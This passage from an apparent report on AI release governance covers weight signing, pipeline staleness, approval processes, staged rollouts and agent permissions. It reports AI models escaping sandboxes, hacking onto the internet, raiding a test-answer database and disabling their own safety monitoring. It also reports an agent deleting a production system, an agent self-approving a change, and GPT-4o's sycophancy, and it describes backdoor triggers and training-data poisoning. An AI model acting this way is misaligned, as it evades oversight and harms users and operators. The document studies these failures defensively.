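| Trusts the scheduler | Every scheduled test passed | 1 |
| Checks signatures only | A signed pass for each required test, under the current policy | 3 |
| Checks everything | All the conditions above | 8 |

The trick that got past all three gates was to change the definition of the groups that a fairness test compared. The test's list of inputs did not include that definition, so every digest on the list still matched and the old result looked valid.

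The study measured how often this problem occurs in 714 public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that keeps a list of inputs for each step of a machine-learning pipeline and reruns a step only when something on its list changes. For each of 38,083 commits, the study compared the steps DVC would rerun with the steps it should have rerun, which were found by tracing the code and settings that each step actually used.

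| Rule for rerunning steps | Steps rerun | Commits that reused an outdated result | The same, counting changes to outside libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Follow the written lists | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Add imported code to the lists automatically | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Add outside libraries too | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Rerun everything if an unlisted file changes | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

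Following the written lists avoided most of the work, but 31% of the projects would have reused an outdated result at least once. Evaluation steps were the worst affected, with 4.9% of the results that DVC would have reused being outdated, compared with 2.8% for training steps. This is a particular problem because approvers rely on evaluation results.

Many of the changes were harmless. The researchers examined 40 cases by hand and found that 36 involved a real missing input, but only 14 had plausibly changed the result. One of the 14 was a rewritten system prompt for AI agents the project was testing. When they tried to rerun 40 cases, only three ran to completion with consistent results, and one of those produced a different output. Many of the projects were coursework or hobbies, so the rates at AI companies could be higher or lower.

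The same problem did occur in a serious project, the pipeline that the assessor's office in Cook County, Illinois, publishes for estimating home values for property tax. On January 24, 2024, someone corrected a line in the evaluation script that had capped estimates at 1 instead of keeping them from falling below 1. The line affected statistics on how evenly the office assesses homes. Because the script wasn't on the list of inputs, DVC would have kept the old statistics. The researchers found outdated results in 83 of the 264 commits before the office added its scripts to the lists that August, and in none of the 141 afterwards.

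Rerunning a random sample of old tests is a poor substitute for complete lists. If a company reruns a share ρ of the results it reuses, the chance that it never rechecks a particular faulty one over n releases is

(1 − ρ)ⁿ

With a 10% sample, the chance of missing a given gap is still 48% after seven releases. In the replay, rechecking 10% and fixing each gap when it was found cut the number of commits with outdated results by at most 22%. Automatically adding imported code to the lists cut it by 87%, for only slightly more work. An AI company should also list the inputs to its evaluations automatically, including the system prompt, the filters and the grading program. For a high-tier release, rerunning everything is probably still worthwhile.

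### Checking the files that the server loads

A company can follow all these steps and still serve the wrong model if nobody checks the files on their way to the server. A Kubernetes admission controller usually can't check the weights, because the download happens after it has approved the container.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines this gap in KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on Kubernetes. KServe can deliver a model in four ways. In two of them, the company packages the weights as a container image, which Kubernetes fetches itself, so an admission controller can require an approved digest. In the other two, KServe's own download program fetches the weights after the admission controller has run. These include the usual method, downloading from cloud storage or a site such as Hugging Face. If an attacker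 has replaced the files there, the server starts and uses them.

Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe, has proposed that the download program check the weights before passing them to the server. The company would specify an expected digest, an accepted signer, or both. If verification failed for any reason, including a missing signature, the server would not start. A missing signature has to block startup because an attacker who can replace the weights can also delete the signature stored beside them. The KServe community was still reviewing the proposal when Kliukovkin described it.

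If the server checked only the signature, an attacker could supply an older model that the company had also signed, perhaps one it withdrew for being unsafe. The server should therefore accept only the exact digest that the registry currently lists as approved.

A check at startup also can't detect later changes. Another program that shares the storage could alter the weights, and if the model server then crashes and restarts on its own, it may load the altered weights without a new check. Kliukovkin's design reduces this risk by giving the model server read-only access to the files, but other programs may still be able to write to them.

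### What verification costs

Computing a digest means reading the whole file, which can take a while for large models. Kliukovkin measured the cost with SHA-256 on files the size of models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters:

| Method | 14 GB model | 140 GB model |
|---|---|---|
| Download without checking | 190 seconds | 37 minutes |
| Compute the digest during the download | 190 seconds | 37 minutes |
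| Compute the digest afterwards | 204 seconds | 57 minutes |

Computing the digest during the download added less than 0.1% to the time taken, because the processor easily kept up with the incoming data. Computing it afterwards added 53% for the larger model, because the machine had to read all the data again from disk. The test machine had a fairly slow disk, so the overhead might be more noticeable on faster storage. These figures exclude signature verification time.

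Some companies will want to check a model every time they load it, even if it is already on the machine. Spoczynski and Melara say that computing the digest of a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes, and that a company may need to verify dozens of versions a day.

Graphics processors can do this much faster by working on many pieces of the file at once. In *Sentry* (unrelated to the study of bank changes with the same name), Gan and Ghodsi (2025) checked models as they loaded into a graphics processor's memory. Their system was up to 269 times as fast as an ordinary processor with SHA-3, a less common method, and up to about 52 times as fast with SHA-256. The largest model they tested had 1.6 billion parameters, so the gains could differ for today's biggest models. The system can also compute a separate digest for each layer, which lets an auditor confirm that fine-tuning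 changed only the layers it was supposed to.

Checking the test results takes very little time by comparison. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's gate usually verified nine signed results in less than half a millisecond. Delay is therefore a weak reason to skip these checks, at least for a company that computes digests during the download.

### What a valid signature can't reveal

A valid signature doesn't help if the model was already harmful when someone signed it. For example, an attacker might add poisoned examples to the training data so that the model writes secure code for everyone except one customer, whose name acts as a hidden trigger. The lineage record would be accurate, the digests would match, and the model would pass every test that didn't mention that customer. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that integrity checks can't rule out such backdoors.

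The signature also covers only the stored files, not the training data or the model's answers, as Sharif notes in a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. A user who receives an answer therefore has no proof of which model produced it.

Safe file formats solve a different problem, which is malicious code hidden in model files. Many developers used to save models with pickle, a Python tool whose files can run code when someone opens them. In 2023 and early 2024, people who downloaded certain models from public sites received programs that could steal data or give attackers access to their computers. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend Safetensors, a format for storing weights without executable code. A company should require such a format, because it takes little effort and prevents this class of attacks.

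A safe file format doesn't prevent harmful behavior in the weights themselves. In one demonstration that Chaudhuri and colleagues describe, researchers altered a few of a popular model's weights so that it spread misinformation, then uploaded it under a name that looked legitimate. A safe format would have stored those weights faithfully. Checking for the real publisher's signature would have shown that the upload was fake, but only because the real publisher hadn't made the change.

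## Deciding whether a model may be released, and withdrawing it

An approver can use signatures and lineage records to identify exactly which model a team wants to release, but she still has to decide whether people should be able to use it. That decision depends on what evidence she receives and whether she is free to refuse.

### What the approver needs to see

OpenAI bases decisions to release powerful models on two documents. A Capabilities Report assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold for dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons. A Safeguards Report, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, describes the protections against those dangers and how the company checked that they work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reads both and assesses the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

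OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and, above it, Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

"Sufficiently" is vague, but a precise limit is hard to write, partly because a test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do, and users may later find better prompts or tools. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, therefore treats test results as a minimum estimate of a model's abilities. OpenAI has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold because testers couldn't rule it out.

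For the chatbot, a company could start with criteria like these:

| What the approver sees | What should block the release |
|---|---|
| Results for the exact weights, filters and system prompt | A required test is missing or out of date |
| Tests of dangerous abilities, with tools available | Testers can't rule out an ability that the safeguards don't cover |
| Attempts to break the safeguards | Someone found a repeatable way past one that matters |
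| A comparison with the live version's behavior | The new version lies or flatters more, even if users prefer it |
| Notes from people who tried the model | A tester has a concern that nobody has investigated |
| A plan for rollout and rollback | There is no approved version to return to |

The company should fill in the right-hand column before it runs the tests, because people who have worked toward a launch for months can usually find a reason to dismiss a bad result.

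The approver should also write down why she thinks the remaining risk is acceptable and what would change her mind. OpenAI's framework calls for both. For example, she might accept a model that knows some dangerous chemistry because a filter stops nearly all requests for it. If someone publishes a reliable way around the filter, her reason no longer holds and the company has to decide again. For its most capable models, OpenAI also considers every six months whether its published risk report needs an update.

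### Who can refuse

OpenAI's advisory group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject, so the specialists who study the evidence can't stop a release by themselves. A committee of the board oversees the leadership's decisions.

Anthropic assigns the approval to one person, its Responsible Scaling Officer, while Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, assigns it to a corporate body. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a review of a model's safety case before external launch if the model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The framework also requires such reviews for large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

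When a named officer decides, everyone knows who is responsible, but she may be easier to pressure than a committee. A company can combine the two by having a committee write a recommendation and a named officer make the decision. If she approves a release against the committee's advice, the board should receive both the recommendation and her written decision, as it should when an executive overrules an approver.

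A company can more easily refuse to release a model when it has something else to launch. Before GPT-4o's original release in 2024, OpenAI knew it would have little time for testing. According to the Sun Journal, an OpenAI representative said company leaders had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the evaluations found anything alarming. With such a plan, a company can still hold its launch event after a bad result, though with a weaker product.

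### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had passed through its review process, but had to withdraw it within days. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. More seriously, the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

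The update combined several changes to training that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse.

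Before the launch, the model went through four kinds of checks:

| Check | Outcome | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sets of questions on math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | None of the launch tests measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | No block | They mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the behavior "felt" slightly off | Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
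| A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it | People can like being flattered |

OpenAI then had to weigh the numbers against the testers' unease. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched the early feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday, April 28, it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

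OpenAI released the model it meant to release, so limits on who could deploy it would not have prevented this. The release decision rested on inadequate evidence. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but nobody had turned that rule into a test that could block a launch. A company can look for such gaps by going through its rules for the model's behavior and identifying which test would fail if the model broke each one.

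OpenAI could also have followed up on the testers' unease with an experiment. Suppose the old version endorsed an obviously bad plan 10% of the time and the new one did so 20% of the time. Asking each version about 200 questions would have given OpenAI an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and would have taken perhaps a day.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results are good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch, improve its other tests, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

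The commitment to block launches on qualitative evidence is the most important of these because it addresses the decision that went wrong. It is also the hardest to check from outside. OpenAI didn't disclose who made the decision in April, how many testers had doubts, or how strong such doubts must be to stop a future launch.

### Recording disagreement

Giving every tester a veto would block too many good models. If 20 people test each model and each independently wrongly objects to 5% of good ones, 64% of good models will receive at least one objection (1 − 0.95²⁰). But ignoring vague objections is also a mistake, since a tester may notice a problem before she can name it.

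A reasonable compromise is to let any tester delay a release for a day or two while someone turns their concern into a test. Testers should write down their verdicts before they see the A/B results or one another's opinions, because it is hard to insist that a model feels wrong after seeing that users like it. The approver should answer each objection in writing, and the release record should include both. Some months later, the company can check which concerns proved correct and learn which testers' instincts to trust.

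People also have to feel safe objecting. In June 2024, a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. Several current employees endorsed the group's open letter anonymously because they feared retaliation. Roose (2024) reported in the New York Times that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, refused to sign, with about $1.7 million at stake. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's equity and would drop the clause. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline for employees.

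### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Kokotajlo also described a release that had skipped its safety review. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes dated from 2021. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that models above agreed capability thresholds needed a review before their first release, and that the companies had used this process for GPT-4.

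According to Kokotajlo, Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, and some OpenAI employees believed that it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. He said he was told that the board had not approved the test. He also said that the board learned of it from reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

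Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first denied this, telling Roose that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the story appeared, Shaw reversed that denial and said that Bing had run "a small flight" (a limited test on real users) with results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He confirmed that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand and said the board approved it later.

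Fortune (2023) found that a user in India had complained about the chatbot on Microsoft's forum on November 23, 2022, months before its hostile and lovestruck messages made headlines. Semafor reported that Microsoft at first said it knew of no such complaints, then admitted it had missed some.

Kokotajlo's account was secondhand, but Microsoft confirmed its central claim. The company may have considered the test too small to count as a release, even though people in India were using the model. A company should therefore require approval before a model's first conversation with an outside user, however small the test.

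Approval after the fact is a much weaker check, because the safety board must then decide whether to interrupt a running project instead of whether to start it. The board seems to have relied on Microsoft's staff to submit the model for approval. If Microsoft's servers had been unable to load any weights without the board's approval, the engineers would have had to ask first. A company that gives its weights to a partner should require such a check on the partner's servers.

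### Internal use needs its own decision

An AI company's employees often use a new model for months before the public does. Their version may have fewer safeguards and much broader access, for example to the company's source code. A model that is safe as a public chatbot may be dangerous when used this way, so internal use and public release should require separate approvals.

OpenAI had two such failures in 2026. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an unreleased model that had instructions to keep its benchmark results private but hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use, improved its safeguards and then redeployed it to employees. The public appears to have learned of the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

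In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their isolated environment. They broke into a database that held answers to the test at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI had not released the most capable of these models, so an approval check required only for public releases would not have applied to it.

OpenAI responded by slowing its own research. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to deploy. In August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It also paused internal work with Astra, its next major model, wherever the work did not meet new security requirements. OpenAI had determined on August 7 that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold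 for hacking, and it applied stricter monitoring without waiting for certainty.

When the new monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. With GPT-4o, by contrast, OpenAI had gone ahead with a launch despite an unexplained doubt. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

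By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review to move from one stage to the next:

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated machines with no live internet | Mainly isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Company code, messages and more of the internet | More on the model's own behavior, plus access limits and monitoring |
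| External deployment | The public and other organizations | The same, with safeguards suited to the product |

A review before the research stage doesn't guarantee that a model will stay isolated. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes how a model in training used a network misconfiguration on September 20 to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

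OpenAI has also made it easier to stop internal work. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a system called Control Room. Each research job that uses a model as an agent must have an approved safety case, and gets an identification number when it starts. Whenever the job requests output from the model, the server checks with Control Room that the number is still valid. Once someone cancels the number, the model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the servers refuse all requests.

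This puts the control where the model runs, so researchers can't forget to include it in their own code. The quality of the safety cases is less certain. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called a full safety case an "aspirational north star", because AI is harder to analyze than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

Outsiders now see some of the evidence too. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It is allowed to publish unfavorable findings, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that the agreements don't give them the same access as employees, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had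 promised.

OpenAI's process is much stricter than its public descriptions from 2025 suggest, and the company says it has held back at least one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its standards. One weakness is that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions but is not required to. State laws on internal use require little more than a description of a company's approach, so for now the strength of this control depends mostly on OpenAI.

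### Starting with a small share of users

Even a careful approver will sometimes be wrong, and a staged rollout limits the damage. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, and the old model gives a seriously wrong answer in 0.1% of them and the new model in 0.2%. Releasing the new model to everyone at once would cause 1,000 additional failures a day, compared with 10 if only 1% of users got it.

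The company compares those users with an equally large group that still has the old model. The number of conversations it needs in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new failure rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if the models are equally good. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

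Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 trials in each group. The company would expect 23 or 24 failures in the group with the lower rate and 47 in the other.

| Change in failure rate | Conversations needed in each group | Time needed with 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 6 hours |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 2.4 days |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 | 24 days |
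| 0.1% to 0.11% | 1.65 million | 5 months |

Real rollouts need more data than this. The formula treats every conversation as independent, but one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. The company also needs a way to recognize failures. If its software catches every real failure but wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, the share of flagged conversations rises only from about 1.1% to 1.2%, and the company needs about 182,000 conversations in each group, almost eight times as many.

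A company should not wait for statistical significance before acting on a severe harm. If the new model gives one user working instructions for a weapon, the company should stop the rollout immediately and investigate.

A random 1% of users is also the wrong starting group when the main danger is misuse, because it may include a criminal. A company can start with people it has vetted instead. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest hacking abilities before the model's general release. OpenAI warned that the safeguards in the public version might sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and an approver should weigh that disruption too.

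### Harms that a staged rollout misses

A rollout can detect only the harms that someone measures. GPT-4o's A/B test measured whether users liked the answers, and they did. Testing the model on a hundred times as many people would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The model would probably also have passed every stage of a slower rollout judged by the same numbers.

Some harms also take longer to appear than the rollout lasts. If a chatbot encourages lonely people to depend on it, the effects may build up over months. A company can find some of these problems by reading complaints and asking volunteers about their experience, but neither method is quick or reliable.

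Rare triggers are a separate problem. Suppose a model behaves dangerously only after a particular phrase, which appears in one conversation in a million. The chance that it appears at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

The chance of seeing the phrase at least once in the 23,500 conversations from the earlier example is about 2.3%. The company would need about 3 million conversations to raise that chance to 95%, and someone would still have to notice what the model did next. After the full release, the phrase would come up about once a day.

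Ordinary traffic is even less likely to expose a trigger that an attacker planted, because the attacker can choose a phrase that nobody would type by accident. To guard against such triggers, the company has to rely on its controls over training data and on tests designed to find hidden behavior.

### Rolling back

Returning a large service to an earlier model takes time because the old weights have to be loaded on enough servers to handle the traffic, and they must still work with the current code and tools. OpenAI took about a day to roll back GPT-4o, to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. If a chatbot with a million conversations a day moved its traffic to the old model at a steady rate over 24 hours, the faulty model would handle about half a million more conversations.

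A company can roll back a model faster if it keeps the old version running on some servers until the new one has proved reliable, and if it practices the switch. It should also decide in advance what will trigger a rollback. Software can pause a rollout automatically when a measured failure rate crosses a limit, but people have to decide when the evidence is a stream of screenshots showing strange outputs.

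OpenAI's prompt edit on Sunday night was a sensible stopgap because it reached users before the rollback could. But a new prompt can cause its own problems, so someone should still read it before it goes live, even late at night.

After the rollback, the company should withdraw the faulty version's approval in the model registry. Otherwise a server that restarts, or an engineer unaware of the rollback, might load it again. The company should decide separately whether employees may keep using the model. The tests for the corrected version should include one for the problem that caused the withdrawal.

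### Weights that other people have downloaded

A rollback works because every conversation passes through servers that the company controls. When a company publishes a model's weights, other people run them on their own machines, and the company cannot switch those copies off. Deleting the download page only stops people from getting new copies there, and withdrawing the company's signature only affects users who check signatures.

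Withdrawing a model's weights quickly doesn't help much. Suppose 1,000 people download the weights before the company changes its mind, and each has a 1% chance of sharing them again. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Releasing the weights to 1% of users first doesn't contain the risk either, because a single person who downloads them can share them with everyone else.

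When a company releases a model's weights, its filters, system prompt and monitoring stay on its own servers. Anyone with the weights can run the model without these safeguards, or train it further to stop refusing dangerous requests. The approver should therefore ask for tests of a version that skilled people have tried to make harmful, and assume that somebody will eventually build one like it. If the company is unsure, it can first offer the model through its own servers for several months and learn from real use while it can still change its mind.

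## Setting permissions for AI agents that write, review and deploy code

Companies designed their approval rules for people, who write code slowly enough for a colleague to read it. At the leading AI companies, models now write most of the code, review some of it, and often have enough access to deploy it. Approval can still work, but a company has to decide whose permissions an agent uses and whether a model's approval counts.

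### How much code AI writes

| Company and date | Share written by AI | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | More than 90% | "Contributions" to its code |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | More than 80% | Code merged (accepted into the shared code) |
| Google, April 2026 | About 75% | New code, which engineers then review |

Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* takes the September figure from the filing for Anthropic's share offering. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define "contribution", which could mean a line, an edit or a whole set of edits. The May figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Jacobs's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* puts the AI-generated share of Google's new code at 25% in October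 2024 and 50% in late 2025.

OpenAI's disclosures are less direct. Leading engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic said in January that AI wrote all of their code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). In July, Transformer reported that OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power used for internal AI coding a hundredfold in six months.

These percentages depend heavily on what a company counts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90% of the code on many of its teams, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the company-wide average was nearer 50%.

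The volume of code matters more for approval than the share. Anthropic's filing says that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the second quarter, the company had put the increase at 8 times, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. If a colleague needed 20 minutes a day to review one engineer's code in 2024, reviewing 45 times as much at the same pace would take 15 hours. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

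TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool. Only 48% said they always checked AI-written code before committing it, although 96% did not trust it to work correctly.

### The AWS Cost Explorer disruption

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending on Amazon's cloud, stopped working in one region. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused the disruption. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that an account can use.

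The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's story, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Amazon published its reply the next day and commented further to reporters.

| Question | The Financial Times' account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| What caused it? | Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | An engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
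| What part did AI play? | The agent had the same permissions as its operator | A coincidence, since any tool or manual action could have done it |
| Did a second person approve the change? | No, though this was normally required | Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access afterwards |
| How serious was it? | A 13-hour interruption | One service in one region, with no inquiries from customers |
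| Was there a second case? | Yes, involving Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |

Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment, according to TechTarget. Under either account, the engineer's role was too broad and allowed a destructive change without a second person's approval. The remedy in both cases is a narrower role and a required second approval.

Amazon is right that a person could have done the same damage by hand. This supports limiting the role's permissions, but it is weak evidence that the agent's involvement was irrelevant. An engineer who unexpectedly has permission to delete a live system may never notice, and would probably hesitate before using it. An agent looking for the quickest way to finish a task may delete the system as soon as that seems useful. Amazon said, however, that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common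 with AI tools.

Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorization before it takes any action, unless the user changes that setting. This safeguard is useful, but it isn't two-party control, because the person who gives authorization is normally the engineer who gave Kiro the task. She may approve a bad plan for the same reason she asked for it.

The new peer review addresses this, but The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents. If the peer approves only a period of access and not each action, a deletion could still go through without the peer seeing it.

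### An identity for each agent

When an agent runs under an engineer's account, the company can't restrict the agent without also restricting the engineer, and can't tell from its logs which of them deleted a file. The company should therefore give each agent a separate service identity for each task, and record who started the agent, what they asked it to do, and which model it uses.

Suppose the engineer at the chatbot company asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent's identity lets it read the code, edit a private copy, run the tests on a machine without users' data, and submit a proposed change. This access expires after four hours or when the task ends, whichever comes first. The agent can't test its fix by deploying it, because its identity has no access to production.

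The agent also needs a separate machine or container. On the engineer's laptop, it could find her saved passwords and tokens and use them to act as her, which would defeat the purpose of the separate identity.

An agent should never have more access than the person who started it. Otherwise, an engineer who isn't allowed to read customers' conversations could ask an agent to read them for her. If the agent starts other agents, they should get no more access than it has, and the company should treat the whole group as one party.

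Instructions can't replace these limits. A company can tell an agent to stay out of production, but the agent may misunderstand the instruction or lose track of it during a long task. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, told TechTarget that AI guardrails are "suggestions rather than hard boundaries". Withholding access to production does set a hard boundary, as long as the agent can't grant itself that access.

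### What an agent may do alone

Most of the necessary controls already exist for people, and a company can extend them to agents:

| What the agent wants to do | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Edit a private copy of the code and run tests | Its own temporary access |
| Propose a change | Its own temporary access, with its engineer's name on the proposal |
| Merge a low-tier change | Passed automatic checks, including a review by a separate model |
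| Merge a medium-tier change | Approval from a person who didn't direct the agent |
| Merge a high-tier change | Approval from two people who didn't direct the agent |
| Start a rollout | An approved version |
| Delete data, send payments or publish files | A person's approval of that exact action |
| Change monitoring, permissions or release rules | Not allowed |

The rule against directing and approving the same change prevents one engineer from being the only person to check an agent's code. Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a new feature, skims the 600 lines it writes, and approves them as the reviewer. The record lists an author and a reviewer, but only one person has looked at the code, and she may understand it less well than if she had written it. The company should count her as the author and require someone else's approval.

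In the UK government's test, an agent gave that approval itself. To prevent this, the agent must have no way to log in to an approver's account.

Irreversible actions need a person's approval even when the agent is working on an approved task. The request should show the exact command, what it would delete or send, and whether a backup exists. The system should produce this description instead of the agent, because an agent that has misunderstood the situation will also describe it wrongly. The approval should cover a single run of that command.

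A company can reduce the number of these requests by making more actions reversible. For example, its storage system could keep deleted files for 30 days and let only a person erase them sooner. An agent could then delete a temporary folder without asking. Approvers would see only the cases that matter, which helps because they pay less attention as requests pile up.

Agents that help run a service need some access to production. For example, an agent might watch a rollout overnight and pause it when errors rise, or roll back to an earlier version that is still approved. It should not be able to use the emergency bypass, because that would let it deploy an unreviewed fix whenever it judged the situation urgent. The company should also limit how many production changes agents can make in an hour, because a hundred copies of an agent can repeat the same mistake on a hundred systems before anyone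 reads the first alert.

### Files that agents can't change

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent may treat a monitor as ordinary code to tidy up, so a company can't prevent such changes by screening out agents with bad intentions.

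It can instead keep a list of protected files that no agent's identity can edit:

- the programs and settings that monitor agents and send alerts
- the lists of who has access to what
- the release rules, including the required tests and approvals
- the agents' own standing instructions and lists of tools
- the list of protected files itself

Version control and the production system should both enforce the list. If only version control does, an agent with access to production could switch off the running monitor without changing its code.

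Agents will sometimes have a good reason to request a change to one of these files. For example, a large cleanup of old code might require a new version of the monitoring program. The agent can explain in writing what it needs and continue with the rest of the task. A person then makes the change, and the file's owners approve it. This will slow down some harmless work, but these files should change rarely enough that the total delay is small.

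The tests used to decide whether a model may be released should have the same protection. According to Business Standard, Anthropic uses Claude to write and review code and to automate evaluations and safety audits. An agent that could edit both a model's training code and the tests for that model would be both author and evaluator, and a company should separate those roles when people hold them.

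### What AI reviewers catch

AI code review is already common. According to GitHub figures cited in Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*, GitHub's Copilot tool has carried out more than 60 million reviews, and more than one in five reviews on the site involves an agent.

Anthropic has expanded its use of AI review since 2025, when Claude helped review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files, and recheck small updates to changes that people had already approved. By June 2026, a Claude reviewer was reading proposed changes across the company's code before they could merge. Anthropic tested this reviewer on older code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is valuable because those bugs had escaped every check the company used at the time, but Anthropic didn't say how many false alarms the reviewer raised.

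The most thorough measurement so far is *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft examined whether a company could let AI write and review its code with little or no human supervision. They collected 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught the bug before merging in half of the changes, and someone found it afterwards in the rest. AI reviewers examined each change without being told that it contained a bug, and a review counted as a success if one of its top five comments identified the bug.

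| Reviewer | Bugs caught before merging | Bugs found afterwards | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original human reviewers | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| The best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Both together | 100% | 64.2% | 82.1% |

The human score of 50% results from how the researchers chose the bugs, so the table doesn't show that AI reviews code better than people do. The 64.2% score is more informative because it covers bugs that had passed human review. The best AI reviewer took about ten minutes and cost about $3 per change. AI reviewers also improved quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, the best February model tested, caught 47.7% of all the bugs, and by July Opus 5 caught 71.9%.

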